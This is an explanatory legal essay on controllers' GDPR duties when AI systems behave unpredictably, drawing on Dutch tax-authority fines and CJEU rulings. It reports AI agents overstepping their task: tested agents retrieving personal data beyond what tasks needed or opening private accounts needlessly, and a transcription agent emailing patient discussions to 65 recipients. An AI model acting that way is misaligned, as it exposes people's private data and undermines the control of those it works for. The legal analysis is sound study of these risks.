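# Data protection duties of control and AI systems whose behaviour cannot be foreseen

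## What the law asks of a controller, and how learned systems are unpredictable

Data protection law governs what organisations may do with information about living people. The main European law is the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, which has applied since May 2018. The United Kingdom keeps an amended version. Most of the GDPR's duties fall on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, and the controller must also be able to prove that it complies. These duties rest on the assumption that a controller knows roughly what its systems do with the data. That assumption is less safe for learned systems, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules their makers wrote. Credit-scoring systems, language models and AI agents can do things with personal data that the controller did not choose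 and often could not foresee. Lawyers and regulators disagree about what the controller owes when that happens.

Suppose a clinic uses an AI agent to fetch test results for its doctors. An AI agent is a learned system that receives a goal, chooses its own steps and acts through tools such as email or databases. A doctor asks it for two laboratory values. The records tool would accept a request for those two fields alone, but the agent requests every field and also receives the patient's diagnoses, national ID number and home address. It then reports the two values correctly. Nobody told it to retrieve the extra data, nobody outside the clinic has seen that data, and the doctor may never find out. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten AI models for this kind of overreach, using invented records, and all ten took data they did not need in some cases.

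Opening the record is enough to bring the law in, because Article 4(2) counts retrieval and consultation as processing, though a layperson might not call it a leak. Health data also fall under Article 9, which prohibits processing them unless an exception applies, and the exception for medical care covers only processing that is necessary for that care. Whether the clinic is at fault for what its agent did depends on more provisions than these two.

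### Where the duty to keep control comes from

Lawyers derive the "duty to retain control over data" from a definition, a set of principles and several rules about measures in the GDPR, which has no article with that title.

Article 4(7) of the GDPR defines the controller as whoever, alone or jointly with others, determines the purposes and means of the processing. A handbook chapter, *AI Meets the GDPR* (2025), describes these as the why and the how. Following the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where the EU's data protection authorities agree common positions, the chapter divides the means into essential and non-essential. A controller can leave non-essential means, such as the type of storage hardware, to a supplier and remain the controller. Essential decisions about which types of data to process, about whom, for how long and for which recipients belong to the controller, and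 anyone else who makes them becomes a controller too.

The clinic's agent made a choice of that protected kind when it requested every field. But it cannot become a controller, because it is neither a person nor an organisation. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidance from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), classes agents as means of processing, like any other system a controller might pick. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) likewise describes the agent as the controller's instrument, and adds that this settles who is liable but not whether the action was authorised, proportionate or reversible.

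Article 5(1) requires the controller to process personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently. The controller must collect them for specified purposes and not use them in incompatible ways (purpose limitation), take no more than those purposes need (data minimisation), keep them accurate, hold them in identifiable form no longer than necessary (storage limitation), and protect them against loss and unauthorised use. The clinic's clearest problem is data minimisation, because the doctor's purpose needed only two fields. The same problem arises in the AEPD's example of someone who wants to know whether an employee is on the guest list for an event. That person can download the whole list or ask the organiser about one name, and the choice matters equally whether a clerk or an AI agent does the checking.

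Under Article 5(2), the accountability principle, the controller is responsible for complying with all of this and must be able to demonstrate compliance. The Hellenic Data Protection Authority's *The accountability principle* describes proving compliance at any time as a further task. The clinic therefore needs its own evidence, rather than waiting for a patient to show that the agent overreached. In practice, this means a log of what the agent requested and some reason to think that the requests were necessary.

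Under Article 24, the controller must take appropriate technical and organisational measures to ensure and demonstrate compliance, and must review them where necessary. Under Article 25, it must build the data protection principles into the processing, both when it chooses the means and while the processing runs. By default, it may process only the data that each specific purpose requires. A records tool that returns every field on request is hard to reconcile with that default.

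Article 29 forbids processors (organisations that handle data on the controller's behalf), and any person acting under the controller's authority, to process data except on the controller's instructions. This wording suits employees and contractors but not an agent, which is not a person and cannot owe a duty, so the clinic has to achieve the same result through its own measures. The doctor did not breach this article, since she asked for only two values.

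Article 32 requires security appropriate to the risk, including, where appropriate, regular testing of whether the measures work. A security failure may amount to a "personal data breach", which the controller must normally report to its authority within 72 hours. Under the GDPR's definition, unauthorised access alone can be a breach. It is not obvious that the clinic has suffered one, because the clinic supplied the agent's credentials. Where processing is likely to put people at high risk, particularly if it uses new technologies, Article 35 requires the controller to assess the impact before the processing begins. The clinic would have had to write down what it expected the agent to do with patient records before giving it access to them.

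Article 22 stands somewhat apart, restricting decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that a system takes without meaningful human involvement.

These provisions are worded differently, and much of the later disagreement starts with those differences. Article 5(2) makes the controller responsible without qualification. Articles 24, 25 and 32 require "appropriate" measures, weighed against the risks to people, and Articles 25 and 32 also allow for cost. Even Article 5 is mixed, because its accuracy principle requires reasonable steps and its security principle requires appropriate measures. So if the clinic took every sensible precaution and the agent opened the whole record anyway, a lawyer who starts from Article 5(2) and one who starts from Article 24 may well reach different answers.

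### Two senses of control

The articles in the previous section concern an organisation's control over its own processing, but the GDPR also uses "control" to mean individuals' control over their data. Recital 7, part of the regulation's explanatory preamble, states that "natural persons should have control of their own personal data". People exercise this control by giving or refusing consent, by asking to see, correct or erase what an organisation holds about them, and by objecting to its use.

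A controller's control over its processing and people's control over their data often fail together. In *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach*, the Canadian law professor Scassa describes a case from an Ontario hospital. A physician left the hospital in 2023 but kept receiving invitations to its meetings at his personal email address. In September 2024 he installed Otter.ai, a transcription tool that acts as an agent, and connected it to his calendar. The tool joined a liver-disease meeting that he no longer attended, transcribed the discussion of seven patients, and emailed a summary with a link to the full transcript to all 65 people on the invitation. The hospital asked the recipients to delete the message, but twelve had not confirmed doing so when the province's privacy commissioner wrote to the hospital with recommendations. The hospital had lost control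 of its own processing, and as a result seven patients lost control of their data. Ontario's health privacy statute governed the case, not the GDPR, but the same kind of failure can occur under the GDPR.

An organisation can also have full control over personal data while the individuals concerned have none. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools and AI model training* (4 December 2026) discusses people who write to someone who has connected an agent to a private inbox. They probably don't know that the agent exists or that it may read their messages. Even if the company behind the agent knew exactly what happened to every message, the senders would have no say in it.

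An individual's control over their data depends on the organisation's control much more than the reverse. A clinic that does not know what its agent copied, or where the copies went, cannot show them to a patient or erase them on request. Disputes about learned systems therefore focus heavily on the organisation's control, even when people ultimately care about the individual's.

The Ontario tool was fairly predictable. It joined a meeting in its user's calendar and circulated notes, as such tools are meant to do, and anyone who had studied its functions and the invitation list could have foreseen the problem. Ordinary carelessness is enough to explain the incident. Cases are harder when care might not have helped.

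### Four kinds of unpredictability

People call learned systems unpredictable for at least four different reasons, and each of them puts pressure on different duties.

One form of unpredictability is that outputs vary between identical runs. A language model produces text piece by piece, usually drawing each piece at random from likely continuations. A clinic that asks twice for a summary of the same referral letter might get one version that leaves out an old psychiatric diagnosis and another that includes it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), a paper written with financial support from Microsoft, calls a model's precise response "unpredictable and irreproducible". The AEPD, however, attributes non-repeatable behaviour in agents to poorly controlled implementations, not to the technology itself.

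Unpredictable behaviour makes the duty of accountability harder to meet, because one successful test is weak evidence about the next run. Testers therefore repeat their tests. *PrivacySkills* (Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues, 2026), a study of which sources agents consult for personal information, ran each task sixty times for every model and condition. A controller that did the same could show how often its system goes wrong, but whether a low failure rate demonstrates compliance is a legal question.

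Learned systems also make inferences that nobody asked for. In one group of test cases from Zhang and colleagues, an agent retrieves a customer's itemised purchases, which its task does not require, and the purchases support the conclusion that the customer is pregnant. The shop collected receipts, not health data. But *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes, citing case law of the EU's Court of Justice, that inferred information about a person is itself personal data. Pregnancy concerns health, so the strict conditions of Article 9 apply.

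This strains purpose limitation, because a controller cannot specify a purpose for information it did not know it would have, or tell the customer about it. It also strains the accuracy principle, since the customer may have been shopping for a sister. Record-keeping is a further difficulty. An inference of this kind may exist only as a possibility until somebody asks for it, and it is hard to see how a controller would enter that in its records of processing. The tests by Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem. They record whether the agent retrieved the revealing purchases and, in a separate step after the task is over, ask it a pointed question to see whether it will disclose the sensitive fact. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that the retrieval caused the disclosure.

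A model may also retain training data in a form that someone can extract, which researchers call memorisation. A language model, for example, may reproduce a stranger's telephone number from a web page in its training text. *AI Meets the GDPR* describes two subtler ways that personal information can leak. In model inversion, someone who already knows a few facts about a person in the training data works out others by watching how the model behaves. Membership inference reveals whether a particular person's data were in the training set. If a tax authority trained a fraud detector on taxpayers' returns, an outsider who knew a neighbour's age and occupation might, in an unfavourable case, work out something about the neighbour's income.

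Storage limitation and security duties are harder to meet when a model retains training data. A developer can delete the original dataset on schedule and still have some of it in the model. The deployer, the organisation that puts the model to use, may be worse placed, since it may never have seen the training data and so has little idea what the model could reveal.

Finally, an agent chooses some of its steps itself. Reed and colleagues distinguish goal autonomy, which the human user keeps, from solution autonomy, the freedom to decide how to reach the goal, which the user hands over to the agent. Solution autonomy matters a good deal for personal data. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in agents built on language models, points out that a simple interface issues one query that a user could read, whereas a more autonomous agent writes its own queries, decides which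 sources to combine and retrieves more than it returns, and no human inspects each action.

There is fairly direct evidence that agents use this freedom badly. Zhang and colleagues ran 1,182 test cases, each of which could be completed using only the data the task needed. None involved an attacker or a misleading instruction. The share of cases in which a model took data outside that scope ranged from about 7% for a small Llama model to 52% for Claude Sonnet 4. The Llama model's low rate is less impressive than it looks, because it completed only 54% of the tasks. Across the ten models, those that finished more tasks also tended to overreach more (a rank correlation of 0.82), though GPT-5.1 had the second-highest completion rate and overreached in only 21% of cases. Ten models are a small sample, all of them date from 2024 or 2025, and the researchers themselves decided what data each task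 needed. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often today's best models would overreach.

Biéchy and colleagues offered agents a more explicit choice. In one example, an agent booking a ride from an airport had only a flight number and needed to find the arrival terminal. It could ask the user, check a public flight-tracking page, or open the user's private travel account, which also held passport details. All three gave the same answer. Averaged over five openly available models, agents opened the confidential source in 30% of the runs in which they completed the task, and in 45% when the user was unavailable. An instruction to protect privacy and prefer the least intrusive source lowered the 30% figure by about one percentage point. The instruction and labels marking how intrusive each source was together roughly halved it.

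This behaviour makes several duties harder to meet, most obviously data minimisation and the default rule in Article 25. Article 29 is also affected, because it relies on instructions to bind people, and the bare instruction had only a weak effect on the agent. The impact assessment has to describe processing that the agent has yet to devise, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) observes that it becomes difficult to specify in advance what personal data an agent will process or for what purposes. The clinic's assessment might have described the agent's task perfectly and still have missed the request for every field, and on another run the agent might have asked for just the two.

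There are four competing views of what the duties then require. On the strict view, the clinic is responsible for whatever the system does with patients' data, because it chose to use an unpredictable system. This is close to the position of the Spanish and Dutch authorities. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) reports that both hold that the deploying organisation remains responsible even when an agent acts autonomously. On the proportionate view, the clinic must take measures suited to the risk, and if it took them, it has complied even though the agent opened a record it should have left alone. On the mismatch view, the law no longer fits, because it places the duty on a clinic that lacks much of the knowledge and power needed to perform it, while the developer and others further up the supply chain have a good part of both. On the relaxation view, the duties demand too much of organisations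 that want to build or use such systems, and legislators should loosen them.

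## The strict view: choosing an unpredictable system is the controller's own decision

Reed and colleagues set out the argument for the strict view clearly, although they have doubts about it. Their funding from Microsoft matters here, because a rule that makes the customer responsible for everything benefits a company that sells AI services. However, the paper also argues that regulation should reach suppliers, which would benefit such a company much less.

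### Why deploying counts as deciding

An agent is one of the means a controller can choose for processing data. When the clinic lets an agent work out how to fetch test results, it decides that patients' data will go through whatever steps the agent picks. Reed and colleagues therefore treat deploying the agent as a decision about purposes and means, and the agent's later actions as part of that decision. Article 5(2) makes the controller responsible for complying with the data protection principles. Reed and colleagues describe data protection as an outcome-based regime, in which the controller must achieve certain results and, at least in theory, the reason for a failure is irrelevant.

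A controller's responsibility has never depended on its having approved every step. If a receptionist opens the wrong file in the course of her work, her act counts as the clinic's. On the strict view, the clinic is likewise responsible when its AI system retrieves someone's national ID number, even though the clinic wanted only two laboratory values and choosing a method is not the same as choosing each result.

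If anything, comparing agents with employees makes the clinic's position worse. A receptionist who looks up a former partner's records for private reasons is acting for her own purpose and may become a controller herself, which takes some of the responsibility off the clinic. An agent that strays from its task cannot become a controller, so the clinic bears the responsibility alone unless another organisation, such as the supplier, has decided to use the data for its own ends.

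There is also a practical case for the strict view. Reed and colleagues observe, as a criticism of regulation generally, that an organisation that barely monitors its systems can plausibly claim ignorance, while one that monitors them closely collects evidence against itself. If "we could not have known" were a good defence, controllers would be safest buying the systems they understood least. Article 5(2) removes much of the advantage of ignorance by requiring controllers to demonstrate compliance, so a missing log counts against them. Some of the advantage probably remains, because a clinic without logs is also less likely to be found out.

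They mainly doubt the comparison with ordinary legal responsibility. People's legal responsibility for the agents they appoint or the machines they use usually depends on what they could have foreseen and what precautions they took, rather than being absolute. A defender of the strict view can accept that this is true of liability in general and reply that Article 5(2) contains no such qualification.

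### Technical impossibility as an excuse

Data protection authorities have tended to take the strict view when they speak in general terms. After the Italian authority restricted ChatGPT in 2023, the EDPB set up a taskforce to coordinate the EU authorities' work on the service. The taskforce's May 2024 report is best known for the sentence "technical impossibility cannot be invoked to justify non-compliance", which The Decoder's *EU data watchdogs tell OpenAI there's more work to do on ChatGPT* quotes. The article notes that this could matter a great deal for trained models, because a developer cannot simply delete one person's data from them.

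The statement is reasonable given how early the duties begin. Article 25 applies from the moment the controller chooses its means of processing, which for a developer is before training starts. A company that trains a model so that it cannot later correct or remove a particular person's data is responsible for that inability. We would also blame a bank that kept its customers' files in an unsearchable heap and then refused access requests because it could not search them.

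The taskforce was similarly firm about unpredictability that comes from users. OpenAI has to assume that users will enter personal data, and the taskforce's position, according to Global Relay's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges*, is that the company "remains responsible". William Fry's *AI, ChatGPT And The EDPB* (2024), a law firm's summary, explains that OpenAI may not use its terms and conditions to shift the responsibility to users.

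The taskforce's statements are strong, but they do not bind a court, and it presented them as preliminary while national investigations were still running. They also concern a company that both built its model and offers it to the public. A hospital that buys access to somebody else's model did not choose how it was trained. Its decision to buy gave it a much cruder kind of control, so the point about self-inflicted impossibility applies to it less well.

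### The Dutch childcare benefits case

A decision against a real controller would be better evidence than a general statement. Reed and colleagues cite the Italian order against ChatGPT and several authorities' actions against the facial-recognition company Clearview AI, but their most direct example is Dutch. In their account, the Dutch tax authority argued in its defence that its system was autonomous, and lost. The official decisions describe the case differently.

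The tax authority, the Belastingdienst, also pays benefits, including one for childcare costs. From 2013 its benefits office used a risk model to pick out applications likely to contain errors. The Dutch data protection authority describes the model in its decision imposing the first fines, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021). Each month a self-learning algorithm scored all applications on dozens of indicators, such as the applicant's number of children, and staff checked the 100 highest-scoring applications by hand. That comes to about 3,000 checks from March 2016 to October 2018, the period that concerned the data protection authority.

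During that period, one indicator was whether the applicant was Dutch. The model did not distinguish between foreign nationalities, and it classed anyone with both Dutch and another nationality as Dutch. Combined with other indicators, not being Dutch could raise an applicant's score and so the chance of a manual check.

The authority found that the benefits office did not need this indicator, because foreigners who live lawfully in the Netherlands can also claim the benefit. The office could have used a less intrusive one, recording only whether the applicant was Dutch, an EU citizen registered with a Dutch municipality, or the holder of a valid residence permit. Using the cruder indicator was therefore unnecessary and unlawful. It was also discriminatory, since the office had no objective justification for treating Dutch and non-Dutch applicants differently, and the authority held that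 this breached the principle of fairness.

The decision covers two other practices, neither of which involved a learned system. The office had kept the second nationalities of Dutch citizens on file, although it had no use for them. In May 2018 its main database listed 1.4 million people with dual nationality, though the tax authority could not establish how many of them were Dutch citizens who had claimed childcare benefit. Staff had also searched by nationality when looking for organised fraud. In 2014, after reports of possible fraud, they retrieved data on every applicant of a particular nationality. One search returned data on 6,074 Ghanaians and another on 363 Bulgarians.

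In November 2021 the authority fined the Minister of Finance, who was the controller, a total of €2.75 million: €750,000 for the stored nationalities, €1 million for the indicator in the risk model and €1 million for the fraud searches. The authority set the two larger fines above its normal range because a public body had discriminated against citizens. The unnecessary processing had increased applicants' risk of being wrongly labelled as fraudsters. In the wider benefits scandal, some households had to repay tens of thousands of euros and spent years in serious financial trouble.

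### The blacklist

The second case concerned the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV), a database of confirmed and suspected fraud kept by tax officials, which newspapers and politicians called a blacklist. It did not use machine learning, but officials consulted it when they built risk models. Between November 2013 and February 2020 it came to hold more than 540,000 reports on over 270,000 people, hundreds of them children, according to the decision on the second set of fines, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2022).

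The tax authority recorded some people in the database as fraudsters without any proper investigation. When officials did investigate and found no fraud, they often failed to record the result, so the suspicion remained. An entry could lead to closer checks, a corrected tax return or a rejected benefit application. The authority automatically refused to let people pay debts in instalments if they were in the database. It did not tell people they were in it, even when they formally asked to see their data.

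The tax authority's own inquiries also revealed some of what officials had treated as signs of fraud, including gifts to mosques and high deductions for medicines by taxpayers whose surnames ended in "-ić".

In April 2022 the authority fined the minister €3.7 million. The largest part, €1 million, was for processing the data without a legal basis. The rest was €750,000 for failing to define the purposes properly, €750,000 for inaccurate data, €500,000 for poor security, €450,000 for consulting the data protection officer too late about the impact assessment and €250,000 for keeping data too long. Because of the poor security, staff regularly exported parts of the database so that colleagues without access could search them, and the tax authority lost sight of what happened to the copies, a problem that any controller of an AI agent would recognise.

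### Did the tax authority blame its model?

According to Reed and colleagues, the tax authority argued that no human had personally decided to discriminate and that a poorly understood AI model had caused the problem. They write that the data protection authority dismissed this argument.

The two fine decisions do not support this. The minister admitted the violations in both the benefits case and the blacklist case. In the benefits case, the minister also disputed none of the facts and conceded that the nationality indicator had lacked a proper, objective justification. The letter to parliament *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021) confirms that the government had already endorsed the authority's conclusions on the benefits office in July 2020.

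Officials had earlier made false statements, which was worse than pleading ignorance. In July 2017 the head of the tax authority told the data protection authority that the office did not use nationality to select applicants for extra checks. The head of the benefits office did not correct this until April 2019. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens records that the false statements misled the investigators and delayed their work.

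Reed and colleagues write that the authority dismissed the defence, but they cite its advice on draft legislation to help the affected parents, which is not a ruling on the violations. If the minister had relied on the defence when contesting a fine, the decision would probably mention it, and it doesn't. Someone at the tax authority may have offered the excuse on another occasion. Their description of the model is also slightly inaccurate. They write that it marked applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters, but the model distinguished only between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. Officials singled out particular nationalities in their own searches.

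These corrections make the case a weaker test of the strict view. Staff deliberately put the nationality indicator into the model because of what they thought they had learned from earlier checks. The algorithm may well have given the indicator a weight that nobody chose, but the authority objected to using it at all. A near-ideal case for the strict view would be one in which a controller said that its system had surprised it and the authority replied that this was no excuse.

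The decisions still give the strict view some support. In the benefits case, the authority held the minister responsible for a self-learning model without first establishing whether anyone in the office understood how it reached its scores. In the blacklist case, the authority held that it could presume blame once it knew who had committed the violation. We cannot tell from either decision how the authority would treat a careful controller whose system did something nobody had built into it.

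### If a system cannot comply

If the duty is unconditional and impossibility is no excuse, a controller that cannot make a system comply may not use it. This is the harshest consequence of the strict view, but also its best defence against the complaint that the law demands the impossible, because the clinic can always comply by doing without the agent and letting the doctor look up the two values herself. Stopping was also possible in the Dutch cases, where the benefits office dropped the nationality indicator in October 2018 and the tax authority switched off the blacklist in February 2020.

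The Dutch authority gave advice along these lines in February 2026, when it formally warned about OpenClaw and similar open-source agents. Users of OpenClaw give it full access to their computer, including email, files and online services. PPC Land's *Dutch authority flags open-source AI agents as a Trojan horse for hackers* (2026) reports that the authority warned of data breaches, account takeovers and strangers gaining remote access to the machine. The authority called on private users and companies to keep such tools off sensitive systems, according to MLex's *Autonomous AI agents expose users to cyber dangers, Dutch data watchdog warns* (2026). The warning was mainly about security and did not ban the tools, so it does not follow that the authority would object to an agent with narrow permissions merely because its next step is hard to predict.

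*AI Agents Under EU Law* takes a similar view of the EU's AI Act, a separate law that regulates AI systems partly as products. It concludes that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace. The paper makes no exception on the ground that the technology is not yet good enough.

The strict view's argument about purposes and means makes a controller answerable for every breach its system commits, but it does not justify forbidding every system that might commit one. Such a ban would also rule out employees, who open the wrong files at moments their employer cannot predict, and no authority treats hiring staff as a breach. Reed and colleagues think agents are less predictable than staff because agents do not reason as people do and may, for example, mistake a correlation for a cause. That seems right, but it is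 a difference of degree.

A more workable distinction is between systems that might break the rules and systems that will. The word "unpredictable" is somewhat misleading here, because although the clinic cannot know which patient's record its agent will open too widely, it can measure how often this happens, as Zhang and colleagues did in their tests. A controller that finds its own system overreaching in a sizeable share of cases can be sure that breaches will occur, so it can hardly say that it could not have foreseen them. On the strict view, it must reduce that share by technical means or stop using the system. If only rare failures remain, it may perhaps go ahead, but it is responsible for any that occur.

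### Who can prevent the breach?

The argument establishes who must answer for a breach, but not whether anyone could have prevented it. Reed and colleagues think a controller has to restrict an agent technically, because reviewing its decisions afterwards is not enough. But they also think that governance can at best reduce the risk, and that researchers are still working on ways to correct an autonomous system's behaviour.

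A defender of the strict view can accept this. It is reasonable to hold an organisation that benefits from a risky tool liable when the tool goes wrong, whether or not more care would have helped. But a fine for a breach that no precaution could have prevented cannot improve precautions. It can only discourage organisations from using the tool. That is welcome if the tool is a secret blacklist, but less clearly so if it is a clinical agent that also catches test results a busy doctor would have missed. Article 5(2) provides no way to distinguish the two cases.

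The Dutch cases also suggest that clear responsibility may fail to prevent breaches even when prevention is easy. Nobody disputed that the minister was the controller. In 2012 the predecessor of the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens had already advised the government to stop processing dual nationalities unnecessarily. The tax authority concluded internally in January 2019 that its blacklist violated the GDPR, but kept it running for another year. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens also listed earlier violations by the same ministry, found between 2018 and 2021, and saw a persistent structural problem in them. It is hard to say how much the fines changed, particularly because a fine on a ministry mostly moves public money within the state.

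Since 2024 the data protection authority has supervised the tax authority more closely, under a standing arrangement to monitor and guide its compliance, according to Ministerie van Financiën's *Beleidsreactie op brief "Verzoek tot het maken van een plan"* (2025). It then urgently requested a plan to test the tools that the tax authority uses to select people and cases against Article 22, among other things. The plan arrived on the deadline, 1 December 2025. In February 2026, more than four years after the first fine, the data protection authority sent its assessment, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak* (2026), and the two bodies were still discussing how to check the tools.

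## The proportionate view: the duty is to take suitable measures, not to guarantee results

On the proportionate view, the GDPR already separates breaches that a controller should have prevented from those it could not have prevented, because its main practical duties require suitable measures rather than results. Article 24 requires "appropriate" measures, which depend on the nature, scope, context and purposes of the processing and on the likelihood and severity of the risks to people. Articles 25 and 32 add the state of the art and the cost of implementation to these factors. A clinic that sends appointment reminders may therefore take lighter precautions than one that sends HIV results. Neither has to adopt measures that do not exist yet or that would cost far more than the risk warrants.

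Article 5(2) still makes the controller answerable for all this, but on the proportionate view it does not turn a duty of diligence into a duty to guarantee results. The best support for this reading comes from the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU), whose interpretations of the GDPR bind national courts.

### A breach does not prove that the measures were inadequate

The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023). In July 2019 the media revealed that hackers had broken into the Bulgarian revenue agency's computers and published personal data online. The attack affected more than six million people, and several hundred of them sued. One woman asked for 1,000 leva (about €510) because she feared that someone might misuse her data, or blackmail, assault or kidnap her. The agency produced documents about its security measures and argued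 that it could not be liable for an attack by outsiders. A court in Sofia dismissed her claim, partly because she had not proved that the agency had neglected its security.

On appeal, Bulgaria's Supreme Administrative Court asked the CJEU whether the break-in was enough to show that the agency's measures had been inadequate. The CJEU held that it was not. It reasoned that Articles 24 and 32 set up a system for managing the risk of breaches, not for eliminating it. If controllers had to prevent every breach, it would make no sense to let them demonstrate that their measures were appropriate. At least for security, this comes close to rejecting the strict view outright.

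The rest of the judgment is less favourable to controllers. The agency bore the burden of proving that its security was adequate. A national court may not simply accept a controller's account of how it meant to comply. It must identify the risks and their likelihood and severity, then examine whether the measures suited those risks, how the controller applied them and what they achieved in practice. An expert's report does not automatically settle the matter. The CJEU also described the duty as one to avoid breaches "in so far as it is at all possible", which sounds like much more than ordinary care.

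The Advocate General, who advises the CJEU before it rules, had suggested a test somewhat more lenient towards controllers. According to SCL's *Advocate General says that unlawful access to personal data by third parties*, courts were to weigh people's interests against the controller's economic interests and technological capacity. The judgment refers instead to cost and the state of the art, so a small clinic probably cannot excuse itself by saying it lacked expertise it could have bought.

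An AI agent works for the controller, as staff do, so a case about a staff mistake is a closer comparison than one about hackers. In *MediaMarktSaturn* (January 2024), a man had ordered an appliance from a German electronics shop, and his contract listed his address, employer, income and bank details. Staff mistakenly gave the appliance and the papers to another customer who had jumped the queue, but got everything back within half an hour. The CJEU held that this mistake did not by itself prove the shop's measures inadequate. It could indicate that they were, however, because it might result from negligence or from the organisation's failure to take the risks into account. The national court therefore had to consider the shop's evidence as well.

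The German court that referred the case suggested, for example, that the shop could have handled collections with a separate note, apart from the contract papers. Staff might still have confused two customers, but they would have been less likely to give away someone's bank details. Precautions that make a mistake less harmful are particularly useful with learned systems, since the controller often cannot predict when the mistake will happen.

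### Fines require intent or negligence

The CJEU's *Case C-807/21* (2023), better known as *Deutsche Wohnen*, concerned a Berlin property group with about 163,000 homes that had kept tenants' personal data in an electronic archive. The data included proof of identity, as well as tax, social security and health insurance records. When the Berlin data protection authority inspected the group in 2017, it could not establish whether the group still needed the data or had safeguards to ensure their deletion. The authority asked the company to erase the data, which the company said was impossible for technical and legal reasons. The company later took the archive out of service, but in October 2019 the authority imposed a fine of nearly €14.4 million and 15 much smaller ones.

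A Berlin court closed the case because it read German law as requiring a finding against a specific individual before a company could be held liable. The CJEU rejected that requirement. A company is liable for infringements by anyone acting in the course of its business and on its behalf, and the authority need not identify the person responsible. This helps authorities in cases about learned systems, where there may be no individual at fault.

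But the CJEU also held that an authority may fine a controller only if it establishes that the controller infringed the GDPR intentionally or negligently. The German, Estonian and Norwegian governments and the Council of the EU had argued that member states could allow fines without fault. The CJEU disagreed, noting that Article 83, which governs fines, lists intent and negligence among the factors an authority must consider and never mentions liability without fault. It added that the legislators had not thought fines without fault necessary for a high level of protection.

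The strict view therefore cannot be right about fines. Even if deploying an agent counts as deciding what it does, so that its acts are the controller's own, this does not show that the controller was negligent. The Dutch authority presumed blame in the blacklist case in 2022, before this ruling, and it is doubtful whether a presumption would be enough today.

However, the threshold for fault is fairly low. An authority may fine a controller that "could not be unaware of the infringing nature of its conduct", even if it did not realise it was breaking the law. Management need not have known about the conduct. So if an engineer has seen an agent's error figures, the company can hardly rely on the board's ignorance.

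The CJEU took this test from competition law, where a company usually knows what it has agreed with its rivals and may dispute only whether the agreement was illegal. The test is an awkward fit for an error such as an agent sending a letter to the wrong patient, where the controller knows that such disclosures are forbidden but not that one has just happened.

### A processor that strays and an employee who disobeys

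On the same day, the CJEU decided a Lithuanian case about a Covid-19 app, *Nacionalinis visuomenės sveikatos centras prie Sveikatos apsaugos ministerijos* (2023) (*NVSC*). In March 2020 the health minister told the National Public Health Centre to acquire a system for monitoring people exposed to the virus. Staff of the centre exchanged emails with a company about the app and the questions it should include. The app went online in April, and 3,802 people used it before it closed in late May. The centre never bought it, for lack of funding. Lithuania's data protection authority fined the centre €12,000 and the company €3,000.

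The CJEU held that the centre could be a controller because it had helped to determine the purposes and means, even though it had processed no data itself and had never expressly agreed to the app's release. It could have avoided this by expressly objecting before the release. In *When EU Data Protection Meets AI Tools*, the law professor Elspeth Guild (2024) treats the judgment as the first by the CJEU's Grand Chamber on legal responsibility for AI tools, though the judgment never mentions AI. That seems generous, but the judgment's rule about processors matters for AI agents.

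Under that rule, an authority may fine a controller for what its processor does on its behalf. But the controller is not responsible if the processor used the data for its own purposes, handled them in a way incompatible with the controller's arrangements, or processed them in a way that nobody could reasonably think the controller had consented to. In these situations the processor becomes the controller.

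An employer cannot avoid liability as easily when an employee disobeys instructions. In the CJEU's *GP v juris GmbH* (2024), a German lawyer had told juris, a company that runs a legal database, to stop using his data for advertising. He still received two leaflets in January 2019 and, after he complained, another in May. The company replied that it had a system for handling objections, and that either an employee had not followed instructions or acting on his objections would have been excessively burdensome.

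The CJEU held that an employee's disobedience does not by itself free the employer from paying damages, because the employer must ensure that its staff apply its instructions correctly. To avoid liability, the employer must prove that no breach of its own data protection duties caused the damage. *Data breaches not excused by employee error* (2024), a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing, mentions a possible exception, which the CJEU did not address, for employees who act outside their duties and on their own account.

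An AI agent is legally neither a processor nor an employee, since it is neither a person nor an organisation. If an agent departed from its instructions, a court would therefore have to argue by analogy. A hospital that wanted to avoid liability would compare its agent to a processor that strayed from its own. The hospital might argue that it is not responsible for the disclosure, because it told the agent to send results only to the patient concerned and the agent did not follow that instruction.

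*NVSC* excuses the controller by making the processor responsible instead. An agent cannot take over anyone's responsibility, so this argument might leave the patient with nobody to sue. Comparing the agent to an employee avoids this problem. The hospital chose the agent, gives it instructions and can change its permissions, much as an employer can with staff. The comparison is imperfect because the fear of losing her job may restrain an employee, whereas the hospital has to restrain its agent by technical means.

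The agent's supplier may well be a processor if it runs the agent on its own servers. If it used patients' data for its own purposes, it would become the controller for that use, but this is harder to say when its software merely makes a mistake. The hospital allowed the agent to choose its own steps, so an unwelcome step does not obviously conflict with what the hospital arranged. The hospital would be in a stronger position if the contract listed the permitted recipients and types of data.

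### Orders, fines and damages

A single error by an agent can have three kinds of legal consequence, and the controller's diligence matters differently for each.

Authorities can issue corrective orders without showing fault. Article 58(2) allows them to warn a controller that planned processing is likely to break the rules, to reprimand it, to order it to comply, or to restrict or ban its processing. None of these powers requires intent or negligence, and the CJEU based its fault requirement on the wording and purpose of the article on fines. A hospital may therefore have to switch off an agent even if it could not have known that the agent would go wrong. For a company whose business depends on the agent, such an order could be worse than a fine.

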